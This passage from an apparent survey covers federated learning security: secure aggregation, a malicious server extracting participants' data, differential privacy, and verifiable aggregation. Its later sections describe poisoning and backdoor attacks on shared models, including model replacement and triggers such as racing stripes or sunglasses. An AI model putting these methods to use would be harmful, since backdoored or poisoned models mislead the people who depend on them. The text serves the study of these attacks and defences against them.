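With small masks like these, the server could still infer that a clinic sending 11 probably doesn't hold a million. The real protocol therefore wraps numbers round to zero when they reach a fixed size $R$, and picks masks at random with each number from 0 to $R - 1$ equally likely. With $R = 100$, C would send 99 instead of −1, and the total of 120 would wrap round to 20. Every masked value is then equally likely whatever the clinic's true value, so the server learns nothing except the sum.

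An update has millions of entries and needs a mask for each. Exchanging that many masks would be far too slow, so each pair of participants agrees on a short secret, called the seed, which both expand into the same long list of random-looking numbers. They agree on the seed by Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which each participant publishes one key, keeps another private, and combines its private key with the other's public key.

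If B disconnects before sending anything, the server has 11 and −1, which add up to 10 instead of 13. The total still contains the masks that B would have cancelled, +5 and −8. Because A and C might also disconnect before the server could ask them for those masks, every participant splits its private key into shares at the start and gives one to each of the others. Any $t$ shares can rebuild the key, but $t-1$ reveal nothing about it. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes a three-user case where any two shares are enough, so the group can lose one member and still finish. The server collects shares of B's key, recomputes the 5 and the 8, and corrects the total to 13.

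This repair can expose B's private value. If B was only slow, its masked value of 10 may arrive just after the server has learned its masks, and the server can then compute the private value as 10 + 5 − 8 = 7. A dishonest server could also falsely claim that B had dropped out in order to get the masks.

Each participant therefore adds a second, private mask and splits the seed of that mask into shares as well. If B's second mask is 6, B sends 16, and a server that knows only the pairwise masks gets 13 instead of 7. At the end, the other honest participants give the server their shares of B's key if B dropped out, or their shares of the seed of B's second mask if B's value arrived, but never both.

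The full protocol takes five steps:

1. Participants publish their public keys through the server.
2. They split their secrets into shares, encrypt each share for its recipient, and send the shares through the server.
3. They send their masked updates.
4. The server tells them whose updates arrived. Each participant signs the list it received, and continues only after seeing at least $t$ valid signatures on the same list.
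5. They send the shares the server needs to remove the remaining masks.

The fourth step is necessary only if the server may lie.

### How many participants have to be honest

The threshold $t$ determines how much lying the protocol can withstand. To expose participant B's data, a server needs $t$ shares of each of B's two secrets. It might try to get them by telling half of the participants that B dropped out and the other half that B is still there. If $t$ is more than half of the $n$ participants, the two halves cannot both supply enough shares.

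Participants who collude with the server will hand over both kinds of share. With $n_C$ colluders, the server can collect up to $2n_C$ shares from them and $n - n_C$ from everyone else, or $n + n_C$ in total. The protocol is therefore safe if

$$2t > n + n_C,$$

and the sum then contains the updates of at least $t - n_C$ honest participants. With 100 participants and no colluders, $t = 51$ is enough, and up to 49 participants can drop out. With $t = 67$ the protocol withstands 33 colluders but only 33 dropouts, and at least 34 honest updates go into every sum. An earlier version, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), had no step for signing the list. It needed thresholds of two-thirds against a server that lies about dropouts and four-fifths against one that can also read some participants' memory.

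The extra communication is modest. For 1,024 participants with about a million 16-bit numbers each, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that each participant sends 1.73 times as much data as without protection. Dropouts add a lot of computation for the server, which has to recompute each missing participant's masks. In their tests of the simpler version, with 1,000 participants and 100,000 numbers each, the server needed about 5 seconds when everyone stayed and almost 7 minutes when 30% dropped out.

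The protocol protects privacy and nothing else, so a federation needs other techniques to check hidden updates.

### A model designed to leak

Secure aggregation hides the messages that participants send to the server, but it doesn't restrict what the server sends to them. Each update depends on the weights it was computed from, so a malicious server can choose weights that make the updates reveal more about participants' data.

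Fowl and colleagues insert an extra small layer in which every row measures the same quantity, for example an image's average brightness. The rows differ only in their biases, so each row activates above a different brightness. Suppose one row activates above 0.3 and the next above 0.4, and a batch contains images of brightness 0.35, 0.6 and 0.8. All three images contribute to the first row's gradient, but only the last two contribute to the second row's. The server subtracts the second gradient from the first to isolate the first image's contribution, then divides by the bias gradient as before. With 156 such rows, the server can expect to recover more than half of a batch of 64 images perfectly.

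This attack works on sums of updates as well as on single updates. Secure aggregation makes it harder only because a sum includes more images, so two are more likely to fall between the same pair of thresholds. When the sum is very large, the server can try to recover just one image. It sets two thresholds so close together that about one image in the whole sum should fall between them, which gives it roughly a 37% chance that exactly one does.

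Boenisch and colleagues rescale some of the model's weights so that each row activates for very few examples. They leave the architecture unchanged because participants might notice an unfamiliar layer. From batches of 100 examples, they recovered without error more than half of the images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and more than 65% of the film reviews from a text dataset. The server needs a little data similar to the victims' and a suitable layer in the model. It can attack a few participants in a few rounds and train honestly the rest of the time, so the finished model still works.

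Both attacks violate the assumption that the server sends out the model everyone agreed to train. Participants can compare the weights they received, but this won't reveal the tampering if the server sent everyone the same doctored weights. They would need to check that the new weights follow from the previous round's updates, or limit in advance what any update can reveal.

### Different models for different participants

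*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows how a server can single out one participant by sending participants different models. The server sends the victim the proper model and everyone else weights that switch off a whole layer, so that the others' gradients are zero whatever their data. In the example above, A and C would then contribute 0 instead of 4 and 9. They would send 7 and −10, B would send 10 as before, and the sum would be 7, which is B's value. Participants can detect this kind of attack by comparing the models they receive.

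The attack takes one round and works with any number of participants. It would succeed even against a perfect protocol because it doesn't rely on breaking the cryptography. Security proofs for secure aggregation assume that the server cannot influence honest participants' inputs, which is not true in federated learning.

A participant whose gradient is zero everywhere has good reason to suspect an attack and can refuse to continue. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a version that is harder to detect because it manipulates the gradients of only two of the model's weights. The server makes those two gradients zero for everyone except the victim, and trains the victim's copy of the model so that they are non-zero only if a particular image is in the batch. In tests on a small image classifier, this revealed whether the victim's batch contained the image with about 99% accuracy, for batches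 of up to 128 images. Most errors were false positives caused by similar images, which might also interest an attacker.

The remedy is for participants to check that they all received the same model. They can sign a fingerprint of the model and compare it with everyone else's, which requires an extra round of messages. Pasquini and colleagues also propose a method with less overhead, in which participants compute each pairwise mask from both the shared seed and the received model. If two participants have different models, their masks don't cancel and the server gets a meaningless total. The check is much harder to apply to asynchronous systems, where participants work at their own pace and the server combines updates computed from different versions of the model. Pasquini and colleagues considered this an open problem in 2021.

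### A round full of the server's own participants

Signatures are useful only if participants know who made them. If the server delivers all the public keys, it can invent 99 of the 100 participants in a round and receive all the shares of the one real participant's secrets. This breaks the assumption that the other keys belong to independent people.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore require independent key registration, on a public board or through a trusted third party, when the server may be malicious. The alternative is to trust the server for the first message only. The 2016 version argues that this is tolerable because the code for that step is small enough for outsiders to audit or for a third party to run. A server hacked after the key exchange can no longer carry out this attack.

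Registration stops the server from impersonating others, but the server can still register identities of its own. A server that owns 99 of 100 identities can isolate the last update by subtracting its own updates from the total. With $t = 67$, the protocol withstands at most 33 colluders out of 100, so somebody has to make sure the server cannot obtain more identities than that. This is possible when the participants are licensed hospitals, but much harder in a permissionless federation. A higher threshold would allow more colluders but fewer dropouts.

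Participants can also require a minimum number of honest contributors by refusing to unmask a sum unless it includes enough registered participants. The number needed is hard to determine and would change with a larger model or longer texts. In the tests by Shrikanth and colleagues, 64 participants were too few when each contributed eight short sentences. A minimum makes reconstruction harder but does not set a limit on what the sum reveals.

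### Noise from the server, from each participant, or shared among them

Differential privacy does set such a limit, and it applies whatever method the attacker uses. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise that the sum needs to hide any one participant's contribution. Designs differ in who adds it:

| Design | Who adds noise | Whom a participant has to trust | Noise in a sum of 100 updates |
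|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The server, after adding up the updates | The server | $\sigma$ |
| Local | Each participant, enough to protect itself alone | Nobody else | $10\sigma$ |
| Distributed | Each participant, a fraction of what is needed | Enough of the other participants, and the secure aggregation protocol | $\sigma$ if all are honest |

Having the server add the noise gives the best accuracy for a given level of privacy, but a malicious server can skip this step. Pasquini and colleagues noted in 2021 that leading systems nevertheless used this design.

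With local noise, each participant adds noise of size $\sigma$ to its own update before sending it. Independent noise partly cancels, so the noise in a sum of $n$ updates is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n\sigma$, but this is still $\sqrt{n}$ times more than with central noise. To match the accuracy of an average over 100 participants with central noise, a federation with local noise needs 10,000 participants, which is feasible for a phone company but not for a group of hospitals.

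Distributed noise avoids most of this extra noise. If each of the 100 participants adds noise of size $\sigma/10$, the total is $\sigma$. No single update has enough noise to be safe, so secure aggregation has to hide the individual updates and reveal only their sum. Dishonest participants can leave their noise out, so a cautious designer would count only on the honest ones. The threshold of 67 guarantees 34 honest updates, so each participant would add $\sigma/\sqrt{34}$. If all 100 then comply, the sum has about $1.7\sigma$ of noise, which is more than necessary but far less than $10\sigma$.

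Encrypting participants' updates can reduce the accuracy lost to noise. Yıldırım and colleagues trained a classifier for handwritten characters in two ways. When participants added noise to every update, the model's test loss (its error on new data) was 2.37. When the federation encrypted the updates and added noise only to the final model, the test loss was 1.09. The second model also appeared more private, with an estimated $\varepsilon$ of 4.3 compared with 7.3, but these estimates are based on how well one kind of attack worked and are not guarantees. Part of the improvement also comes from adding noise once instead of in every round, so distrust of the server does not explain the whole gap.

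Choosing the amount of noise by testing when one attack stops working can leave participants exposed to another. Shrikanth and colleagues found that every noise level they tried reduced their attack's exact recovery from 78% to zero, while capping the size of the gradients without adding noise had no effect. But their attack depends on close matches between gradients, which noise easily disrupts. In tests by Kalikman and colleagues, the lowest noise level also stopped DAGER, but TIGER still scored 97 on a single sequence. They also found that a model's accuracy after fine-tuning hardly suffered until the noise exceeded $10^{-2}$, ten times the highest level at which they ran the attack, so there may be room for more noise than an attack-based test would suggest.

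A malicious server can also make the noise less effective. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes how the server can alter the weights so that the same record appears in the gradients of many rows. Each copy has different noise, so averaging the copies removes most of it. A properly calculated differential privacy guarantee already allows for this, because no later computation on the output can weaken it. Averaging does defeat noise whose level was chosen because the reconstructed images looked scrambled.

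Even sound distributed noise does not fully protect participants if the server can send them different models. The server can then make the sum depend on only one participant's data. The noise still limits what the sum reveals, but as Pasquini and colleagues point out, the server can attribute whatever it learns to that participant.

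## How can participants check that the aggregator computed the right result?

An aggregator can keep every update private and still send back the wrong model. Each participant knows only its own update and the new weights, which don't reveal how the aggregator combined the rest. An aggregator can cheat in four ways:

- It can drop some updates, or give them more or less weight than agreed.
- It can insert updates of its own.
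- It can return a false sum.
- It can send different models to different participants.

Secure aggregation prevents none of the first three. In the earlier example, clinics A, B and C hold 4, 7 and 9, and the server learns only the total, 20. The server can announce 26, and no clinic can contradict it because each knows only one value. The extra 6 could be the server's own update. The server can also claim that B disconnected, and the protocol will then produce 13. In a federation of 100 with a threshold of 67, it can drop 33 participants this way in every round. Doubling the weight of one hidden update is harder, but a server that sums updates in groups can count one group twice.

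Comparing signed fingerprints, as described earlier, exposes a server that sends out different models, but not one that sends everyone the same wrong model.

When the training data is public, the aggregator can publish all the updates, and anyone who downloads them can recompute the average. Federations that pool private data need a way to check the sum without anyone seeing the individual updates.

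### Checking a sum of hidden numbers

A commitment is a published number that fixes a value without revealing it. In the widely used Pedersen scheme, a participant with value $m$ picks a random number $o$ and publishes

$$C = mG + oH,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are public points on an elliptic curve. Every possible $m$ fits the same $C$ with some $o$, so the commitment reveals nothing. To open it later as a different value, a cheat would need to know what multiple of $H$ equals $G$, which nobody can feasibly compute.

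Commitments add up. If the clinics pick 3, 5 and 1 as their random numbers (real ones are enormous), the published commitments sum to

$$(4G + 3H) + (7G + 5H) + (9G + 1H) = 20G + 9H.$$

The aggregator announces the total, 20, along with the sum of the random numbers, 9. Anyone can add up the commitments and check that the result equals $20G + 9H$. To claim 26 instead, the aggregator would need a number $o'$ for which $6G = (9 - o')H$.

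This check adds little overhead, but it covers only plain sums. Many aggregators first discard updates that look malicious, and would have to show that they did this properly without exposing the updates. They can do so with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement about secret values is true and reveals nothing else about them.

### A filtered average with a public proof

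Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, built such a proof for federations of organisations. In their threat model, up to half of the participants may be malicious and collude, and the aggregator may falsify the result, the filter's scores or the choice of updates. The aggregator sees every update in plaintext, so the design hides participants' data from auditors and other participants but not from the aggregator.

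A round works as follows:

1. Each participant scales its update to length 1. It publishes a signed commitment to every entry and to the original length, and sends the aggregator the values and random numbers behind them.
2. The aggregator adds up the scaled updates and measures how closely each one points in the same direction as the total. This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle.
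3. It rejects updates below a public threshold and averages the rest at their original lengths.
4. It publishes proofs that it computed the similarities, applied the threshold and took the average correctly.

To hide which updates it rejected, the aggregator commits to a 1 for each accepted update and a 0 for each rejected one, then multiplies each update by its hidden number. The filter is simple because proofs are expensive. A proof has to do the same work whatever the data, or its shape would leak information, and this makes sorting numbers to find a median very costly. Even division and square roots are awkward. For a total $s$, a scaled update $u$ and a threshold $T$, the aggregator therefore proves two statements that avoid both:

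$$s \cdot u \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad (s \cdot u)^2 \ge T^2 \lVert s \rVert^2.$$

An auditor can be a participant or any outsider who can read the bulletin board, a public record that nobody can edit, such as a blockchain. Auditors collect every validly signed submission that reached the board before the deadline and check the proof against that set, so they don't rely on the aggregator for the list of inputs. If the aggregator omitted, replaced or added an update, the proof fails. The signatures also cover the round number, so the aggregator can't reuse updates from earlier rounds.

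Lesaignoux and colleagues estimated how long one round's proof would take on a large rented server:

| Weights in the model | Participants | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

The basic version assumes that the aggregator doesn't help a participant submit a wrongly scaled update. Removing that assumption adds 28 minutes of verification in the largest case. Verification time grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so verifying a language model with 8 billion weights trained by 100 participants would take about eight days per round. The method suits hospitals training a small image classifier, because verification adds little to the months they may spend collecting scans.

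The simpler filter reduces accuracy only slightly on average. Models lost 2.7 percentage points compared with undisturbed training, averaged across three small classification tasks and six attacks, with 10% to 40% of participants malicious. With the team's earlier filter, whose correct execution is impractical to prove, they lost 1.8 points. In one of the worst cases, an attack by 40% of participants reduced accuracy on an artificial dataset from 92% to about 80%.

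### Several aggregators, or a committee

Participants can also send their updates to several aggregators and compare the results. If there are three, one honest aggregator is enough to expose a false result, but participants need two to know which result is right. The aggregators have to add the updates in the same order, because rounding can otherwise make honest results differ slightly. Using three aggregators triples the communication, and each extra aggregator might leak the updates. Kasyap and colleagues avoid leaks by having their servers filter and combine encrypted updates, and participants can verify the whole computation as long as at least one server is honest.

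Some designs have no fixed aggregator. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) proposes such a design for hospitals, in which small committees decide which updates count. Each participant first publishes a fingerprint of its update and the size of the change in each of the model's weight matrices, and only then shows the update to four to six other participants, who act as validators. For the test model, the published sizes are four numbers in place of 1.66 million. The previous block of a blockchain determines the validators, so participants cannot choose their own.

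A validator compares the update with the others it holds that round. It rejects the update if at least two of the four sizes are far from the median, or if the update points against the median direction. It then publishes its vote and the numbers it used. Votes count in proportion to reputation, and a lottery weighted by reputation picks a leader to average the accepted updates.

Colluding validators can use their votes to discredit a rival's honest work. Suppose a random committee of five validators with equal reputations judges each update, so three dishonest votes are enough to reject it. If 3 of the 20 participants collude, an honest participant's committee includes at least three colluders about 1% of the time. With 6 colluders this rises to 15%, and with 9 to 44%.

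Abed and colleagues counter this by making votes checkable. Anyone can recompute the size test from the published numbers, and the protocol expels a validator whose vote contradicts its evidence. In simulations with 3, 6 and 9 validators who rejected everything, the protocol expelled all of them and no honest participants. With 9 such validators, the model's accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 77.6% when nobody cheated. Checking updates took each validator about an eighth of a second per round, and the whole protocol added 8% to the time of a round.

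A validator that lied more carefully than these would falsify the direction test, which outsiders cannot recompute because they don't have the updates. The rejected participant has to challenge the vote, and the validator must then disclose its own update and the others it used for comparison. If the participants are hospitals, the disclosed updates may reveal patient records.

Colluders can also get honest updates rejected without casting false votes. If they all submit updates that point the wrong way, they can shift the median that validators compare against. With 8 such attackers among 20 participants, accuracy held at 77.6%. With 10, the committees rejected 96% of honest updates and accuracy fell to 13%. Recomputing the votes would not have helped, because the validators had applied the rule correctly.

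PoCQ also leaves the original problem partly unsolved, because the leader still computes an average. The protocol expels participants for five kinds of provable misconduct, but not for returning a false average. Most participants cannot recompute the average themselves, because they have seen only a few of the updates and the leader's block contains fingerprints and votes but no weights.

### Attested programs and public logs

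With trusted hardware, the aggregator doesn't have to prove each result. It shows instead which program computed it. Remote attestation gives a phone the fingerprint of a program on a distant server, but the phone also needs to know that the program is acceptable and that no other program will get the data later. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe Google's solution:

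1. The operator writes an access policy, which lists the exact programs that may process the data and how often.
2. It signs the policy and publishes it in a log that anyone can read and nobody can quietly edit. An independent non-profit runs the log.
3. A program inside a TEE, called the ledger, holds the decryption keys. The phone checks the ledger's attestation, and checks that the log contains both the ledger's program and the policy.
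4. The phone encrypts its data, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
5. A processing program in another TEE requests the key. The ledger releases it only if the policy lists that program, and records the use.

Without the log, the operator could show a harmless policy to researchers' phones and a different one to everybody else's. Because phones accept only logged policies, a person who reads the log can find every program that might process anyone's data. This works only if the log's operator is honest about its contents and somebody reads it. Phones could also require a signature from an outside auditor, but as of March 2025 Google's production system did not use this option.

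The ledger counts uses because an operator could otherwise run the same program repeatedly and average away the noise that protects privacy. Restarting after a crash carries a similar risk. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that publishes a model every 10 rounds and fails in round 206. The program may resume from the end of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier, because resuming earlier would publish a second noisy version of the same results.

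*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) reports that Google has used the system to study how people use generative AI features. Daly and colleagues have since used it to train models for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. In this version, phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates, and the server's TEEs do all the training. An English model took three weeks to train, compared with two months for its predecessor, and used a third of the privacy budget. People typed about as fast with it as with the predecessor. So far the models have had at most 10 million weights, and much larger ones may need GPUs inside the TEEs.

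An outside auditor can confirm that the model reveals little about any user, but not necessarily that it learned from what users actually typed. The operator may load settings that are not in the log, and even a secret function that alters each person's data before training. Eichner and colleagues allow this because differential privacy holds whatever the function does, as long as it processes each person's data separately.

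All of this depends on the hardware. Eichner and colleagues' threat model excludes physical attacks and leaks through side channels such as timing. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues later found such leaks in the same platform's statistics service (*Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, 2026). In their example, an insider enters fake users who report using five apps on Android, then watches the length of an encrypted message between servers. The message is 190 bytes if the real user's entry matches one of the fakes and 217 if that user has an iPhone. Google now pads these messages by a random amount. The researchers also propose a fix for a similar leak through memory use, but list four other side channels, including the timing of messages, as open problems.

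### When is it enough to catch cheating afterwards?

In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues raised the possibility of a "trusted-but-verified" server. Such a server could cheat, but it would very probably get caught, and its operator would lose reputation, money or legal standing. It is a covert adversary in Aumann and Lindell's sense, run by a well-known company. Google's log partly works this way, since it doesn't stop the operator from publishing a bad policy but leaves permanent evidence.

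Random audits could greatly reduce the computation needed for proofs. Suppose the aggregator commits to its inputs and result in every round, a public draw then selects 5% of rounds, and the aggregator must produce a proof for each selected round. The chance of catching it at least once is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, if it cheats in 50 rounds, but only 5% if it cheats in one.

Detecting a false average late is good enough if the federation can undo the damage. It can return to the last verified model and repeat the rounds since then if the participants are still available and nobody has released the bad model. Signed commitments also help because they let participants prove the fraud to a court or regulator.

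Audits are a poor defence against data leaks because leaked data cannot be taken back. The attack by Pasquini and colleagues, in which the server sends one participant a different model from the others, takes a single round, so participants have to compare models before they send anything. Audits are also a poor defence against a backdoor that the aggregator can plant in one round near the end of training. Checking all of the last rounds before the model is released would be safer.

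### What a correct proof leaves open

A proof can show that the aggregator followed its rule, but the rule may be bad. Lesaignoux and colleagues describe a variant that sets the threshold at the average similarity, which can reject up to half of the participants even when all of them are honest. The proof would still be valid. Their test also compares only the directions of updates, so a participant could submit an enormous update in the right direction unless another rule caps its length.

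The aggregator can also choose whose updates to include. If it invites only clinics A and B, it can prove that the average is 5.5, although the average of all three clinics is about 6.7. The proof by Lesaignoux and colleagues covers every submission on the bulletin board, which prevents the aggregator from dropping updates after they arrive. But whoever runs the board could refuse a submission, and whoever issues the signing keys could issue itself extra ones. A short deadline would exclude hospitals with slow computers. If the aggregator controls the board, the keys and the deadline, the proof constrains it very little.

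Participant selection can distort a model even when nobody intends it. Daly and colleagues found that Google's older system used only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones while training a Japanese keyboard model for 38 days. It favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular times, and 20.5 million phones never received a task. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it equally. The operator still decides which phones qualify and when to stop collecting.

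A federation of hospitals could publish its list of members and use public randomness to choose among them, so that each hospital could check whether the aggregator had wrongly left it out. This is much harder with phones, because there is no public list of eligible phones.

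## What can dishonest participants do to the shared model?

Even a provably correct average can ruin the model if participants send harmful updates. Researchers call this kind of sabotage poisoning.

Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything. A rival company might be content with a small drop in accuracy. If attackers hold a model at 80% accuracy when it could have reached 85%, its owner may never know that anything is wrong. Other attackers want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs they chose. The model otherwise works normally, so its owner has no reason to withdraw it.

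### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples but leaves the training program alone. For instance, a hospital might relabel tumour scans as "healthy". In model poisoning, the attacker writes the model update directly.

Data poisoning is weaker than writing the update directly because the harmful update still has to come out of the real training program. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1. No training data can produce a gradient of 500 for this function, but an attacker who writes the update can enter 500.

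An attack can need far fewer participants if they write their own updates instead of only poisoning their training data. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained a word predictor on Reddit posts with 80,000 simulated participants and tried to make it complete certain sentences with a word they had chosen. Eight participants who wrote their own updates were enough to make this work half the time, whereas data poisoning took 400.

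Data poisoning is the more likely attack on phones because it doesn't require breaking into the training software. Participants who lend their own computers can easily poison the data or tamper with the software, so a designer should assume they can send any update or, in a pipeline, any activations.

### One participant can control an average

Suppose ten participants each send one number and the aggregator takes the average. Nine send 1. The tenth wants the result to be −5, so it sends −59, and the average is (9 − 59) / 10 = −5.

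Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this works for every weighted average in which the attacker's weight isn't zero. If the aggregator multiplies each update $V_i$ by a weight $\lambda_i$ and adds them up, participant $n$ can force any result $U$ by sending

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i.$$

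In the example, each participant's update has a weight of 1/10, so the attacker sends 10 × (−5) − 9 = −59. For a real update, the attacker repeats the calculation for each of the model's parameters. Adding honest participants doesn't help, because the attacker can send a more extreme number. Among 1,000 participants, it would send −5,999.

The attacker needs to know what the others sent to make the average exactly −5, but a rough guess gets nearly the same result. If the nine honest numbers had added up to 12 instead of 9, the same number from the attacker would have made the average −4.7.

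Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the same idea to replace an entire model with one of their own, an attack they call model replacement. Late in training, honest updates are small and partly cancel out, so the attacker can almost ignore them. The attacker trains a backdoor into a copy of the shared model, subtracts the shared model from it, and multiplies the difference by the number of participants in the round. Averaging divides the result by the same number, so the shared model becomes roughly the attacker's copy.

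### Small changes that add up

An aggregator that can see the updates will easily notice −59 among a row of ones. But attackers can do a lot of damage with updates that look ordinary, because honest updates also differ from one another.

Suppose a federation has 100 participants, 20 of them dishonest. The honest updates to one weight average +0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Every dishonest participant sends −0.09, which is one standard deviation below the honest average. About one honest participant in six sends something lower, so −0.09 is unremarkable. Yet the overall average is now

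$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times (-0.09) = -0.01,$$

and the weight moves in the wrong direction as fast as it should have moved in the right one. If this continued for 100 rounds, the weight would end up at −1 instead of +1 relative to its starting point. The random variation in the honest updates would mostly cancel out over that time and shift the result by only about 0.09 either way. The attackers' bias always points the same way, so it accumulates.

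This attack works best when honest updates vary widely around a small average. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that it can work even when all participants draw their data from the same source, which keeps honest updates closer together. Participants in federations that pool computing power often share a source, because the operator can shuffle the public text before handing it out. The attackers estimate the average and the spread from their own machines' honest results, so they don't need to see anyone else's. The attack got past every defence that Baruch and colleagues tried, and with 20% of participants dishonest, it cut the accuracy of a classifier for CIFAR10, a standard set of small photos, by 50%.

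Some of those defences replace the average with something less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example of how the median can fail. Three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two dishonest ones send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1. An honest participant sent that value, but its sign is opposite to that of the honest average, 0.1. The median would have been the same if both attackers had sent −0.1, so they didn't need extreme values.

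### Backdoors

Operators usually judge a model by its accuracy on a test set, which may contain few or none of the attacker's chosen inputs. If one test image in 1,000 shows the trigger, getting every such image wrong lowers the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The trigger can be a pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also planted "semantic backdoors", which respond to ordinary features of a scene. Their image classifier labelled cars with a racing stripe as birds. An attacker could train the model in self-driving cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Any car that passed the advertisement might then brake, without the attacker touching the billboard or the car. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes a version triggered by a person wearing black sunglasses. The attacker makes the training examples with an AI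 image editor so that the sunglasses look natural.

In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, one attacker in one round was enough to make the model produce the planted answer 100% of the time. They also changed the attacker's training objective to penalize unusual updates, in order to hide from an aggregator that looks for them. Baruch and colleagues instead planted backdoors with small changes. With 20% of participants dishonest, this worked on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, without hurting normal accuracy.

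Later honest updates may overwrite a backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that this can happen when only one participant attacks. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker controlling fewer than 1% of the participants could make a backdoor persist. An attacker can also wait until near the end of training, when few honest rounds remain.

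### How many phones could an attacker control?

Many papers on poisoning assume that 20% to 50% of participants are dishonest. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, argue that this is unrealistic for phones. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Buying that many at \$25 each would cost more than \$6 billion. Criminals who had hacked that many phones could make money more directly by stealing bank logins. An insider at the company that makes the app might compromise a large share of the phones, but could probably take over the server as well.

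They consider 0.1% a plausible upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each phone. They tested attacks at these levels on simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 participants, with 25 to 50 selected per round. The attackers tried only to lower overall accuracy, and the server took a plain average:

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
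|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (photos) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |

The paper is inconsistent about FEMNIST. Its results section gives losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, while the figures above imply 2 and 10. The 9-point loss on the shopping records is also hard to call harmless.

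Norm bounding, a simple defence, removed most of the damage. The server picks a maximum length for updates and scales down any that exceed it. If 50 participants take part in a round, each can move the average by at most a fiftieth of that maximum. With this defence, attacks by up to 1% of participants reduced the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Limiting how much data each phone may contribute also worked well against data poisoning.

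Large federations of phones are hard to attack mainly because the server selects so few phones for each round. If 0.01% of phones are compromised and each round uses 50, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised phone. But Shejwalkar and colleagues say that production systems may use up to 5,000 phones per round, in which case about 39% of rounds would include at least one compromised phone. With plain averaging, a single compromised phone can ruin the model in any of those rounds, so a large phone federation still needs a defense such as norm bounding.

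They also scored each run by the best accuracy the model reached during training. This score is reasonable if the operator tests every version and keeps the best one, but it understates the damage if an attacker ruins the model late in training and the operator releases the last version.

### Problems with the tests

Later reviews found that unrealistic tests can make both attacks and defences look better than they are. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 papers that propose defences and found that many used tests that favour the defence. About 30% used only MNIST, which is so easy that a model may survive an attack without any defence. About 40% tried only crude attacks, such as sending random noise, and about half gave all participants similar data, which makes attackers easier to spot.

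Only 24% of the papers tested the phone setting, where attackers have a harder time. Khan and colleagues attacked a word predictor trained on posts from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a programming forum, with 50 users selected per round. The attack had no effect, even though the server used a plain average. Some defences don't suit the phone setting because they rely on each participant's history, and most phones rarely take part.

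Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, retested six backdoor attacks under stricter conditions. They simulated 100 participants with different data, computing power and connections, and selected 10 at random per round. Between 1% and 10% were dishonest, and these couldn't scale up their updates. The server used no defence. Several attacks that had looked almost universally strong under idealised conditions now depended heavily on the dataset:

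- On photos, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still worked well.
- On hospital records, one attack worked consistently and three others did much worse.
- On shopping records, one attack briefly reached a high success rate, but the model's normal accuracy collapsed at the same time, which an operator would notice.

Adding more attackers didn't always make an attack more effective. Many attacks also succeeded in some rounds and failed in others, so a single measurement at the end of training could be misleading. Chen and colleagues recommend averaging attack success over the last 10% of rounds and also reporting normal accuracy.

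Few operators seem to have acted on the research. Of the 14 federated learning platforms Chen and colleagues listed, 11 had no built-in defence against poisoning.

These papers also differ widely in what they mean by "realistic". The lowest dishonest share that Chen and colleagues tested, 1%, is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for model poisoning. Chen and colleagues also place a strong restriction on attackers by banning scaled-up updates. They argue that scaling damages normal accuracy and exposes the attacker, but this helps only if someone is monitoring for it.

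### Attackers who never communicate

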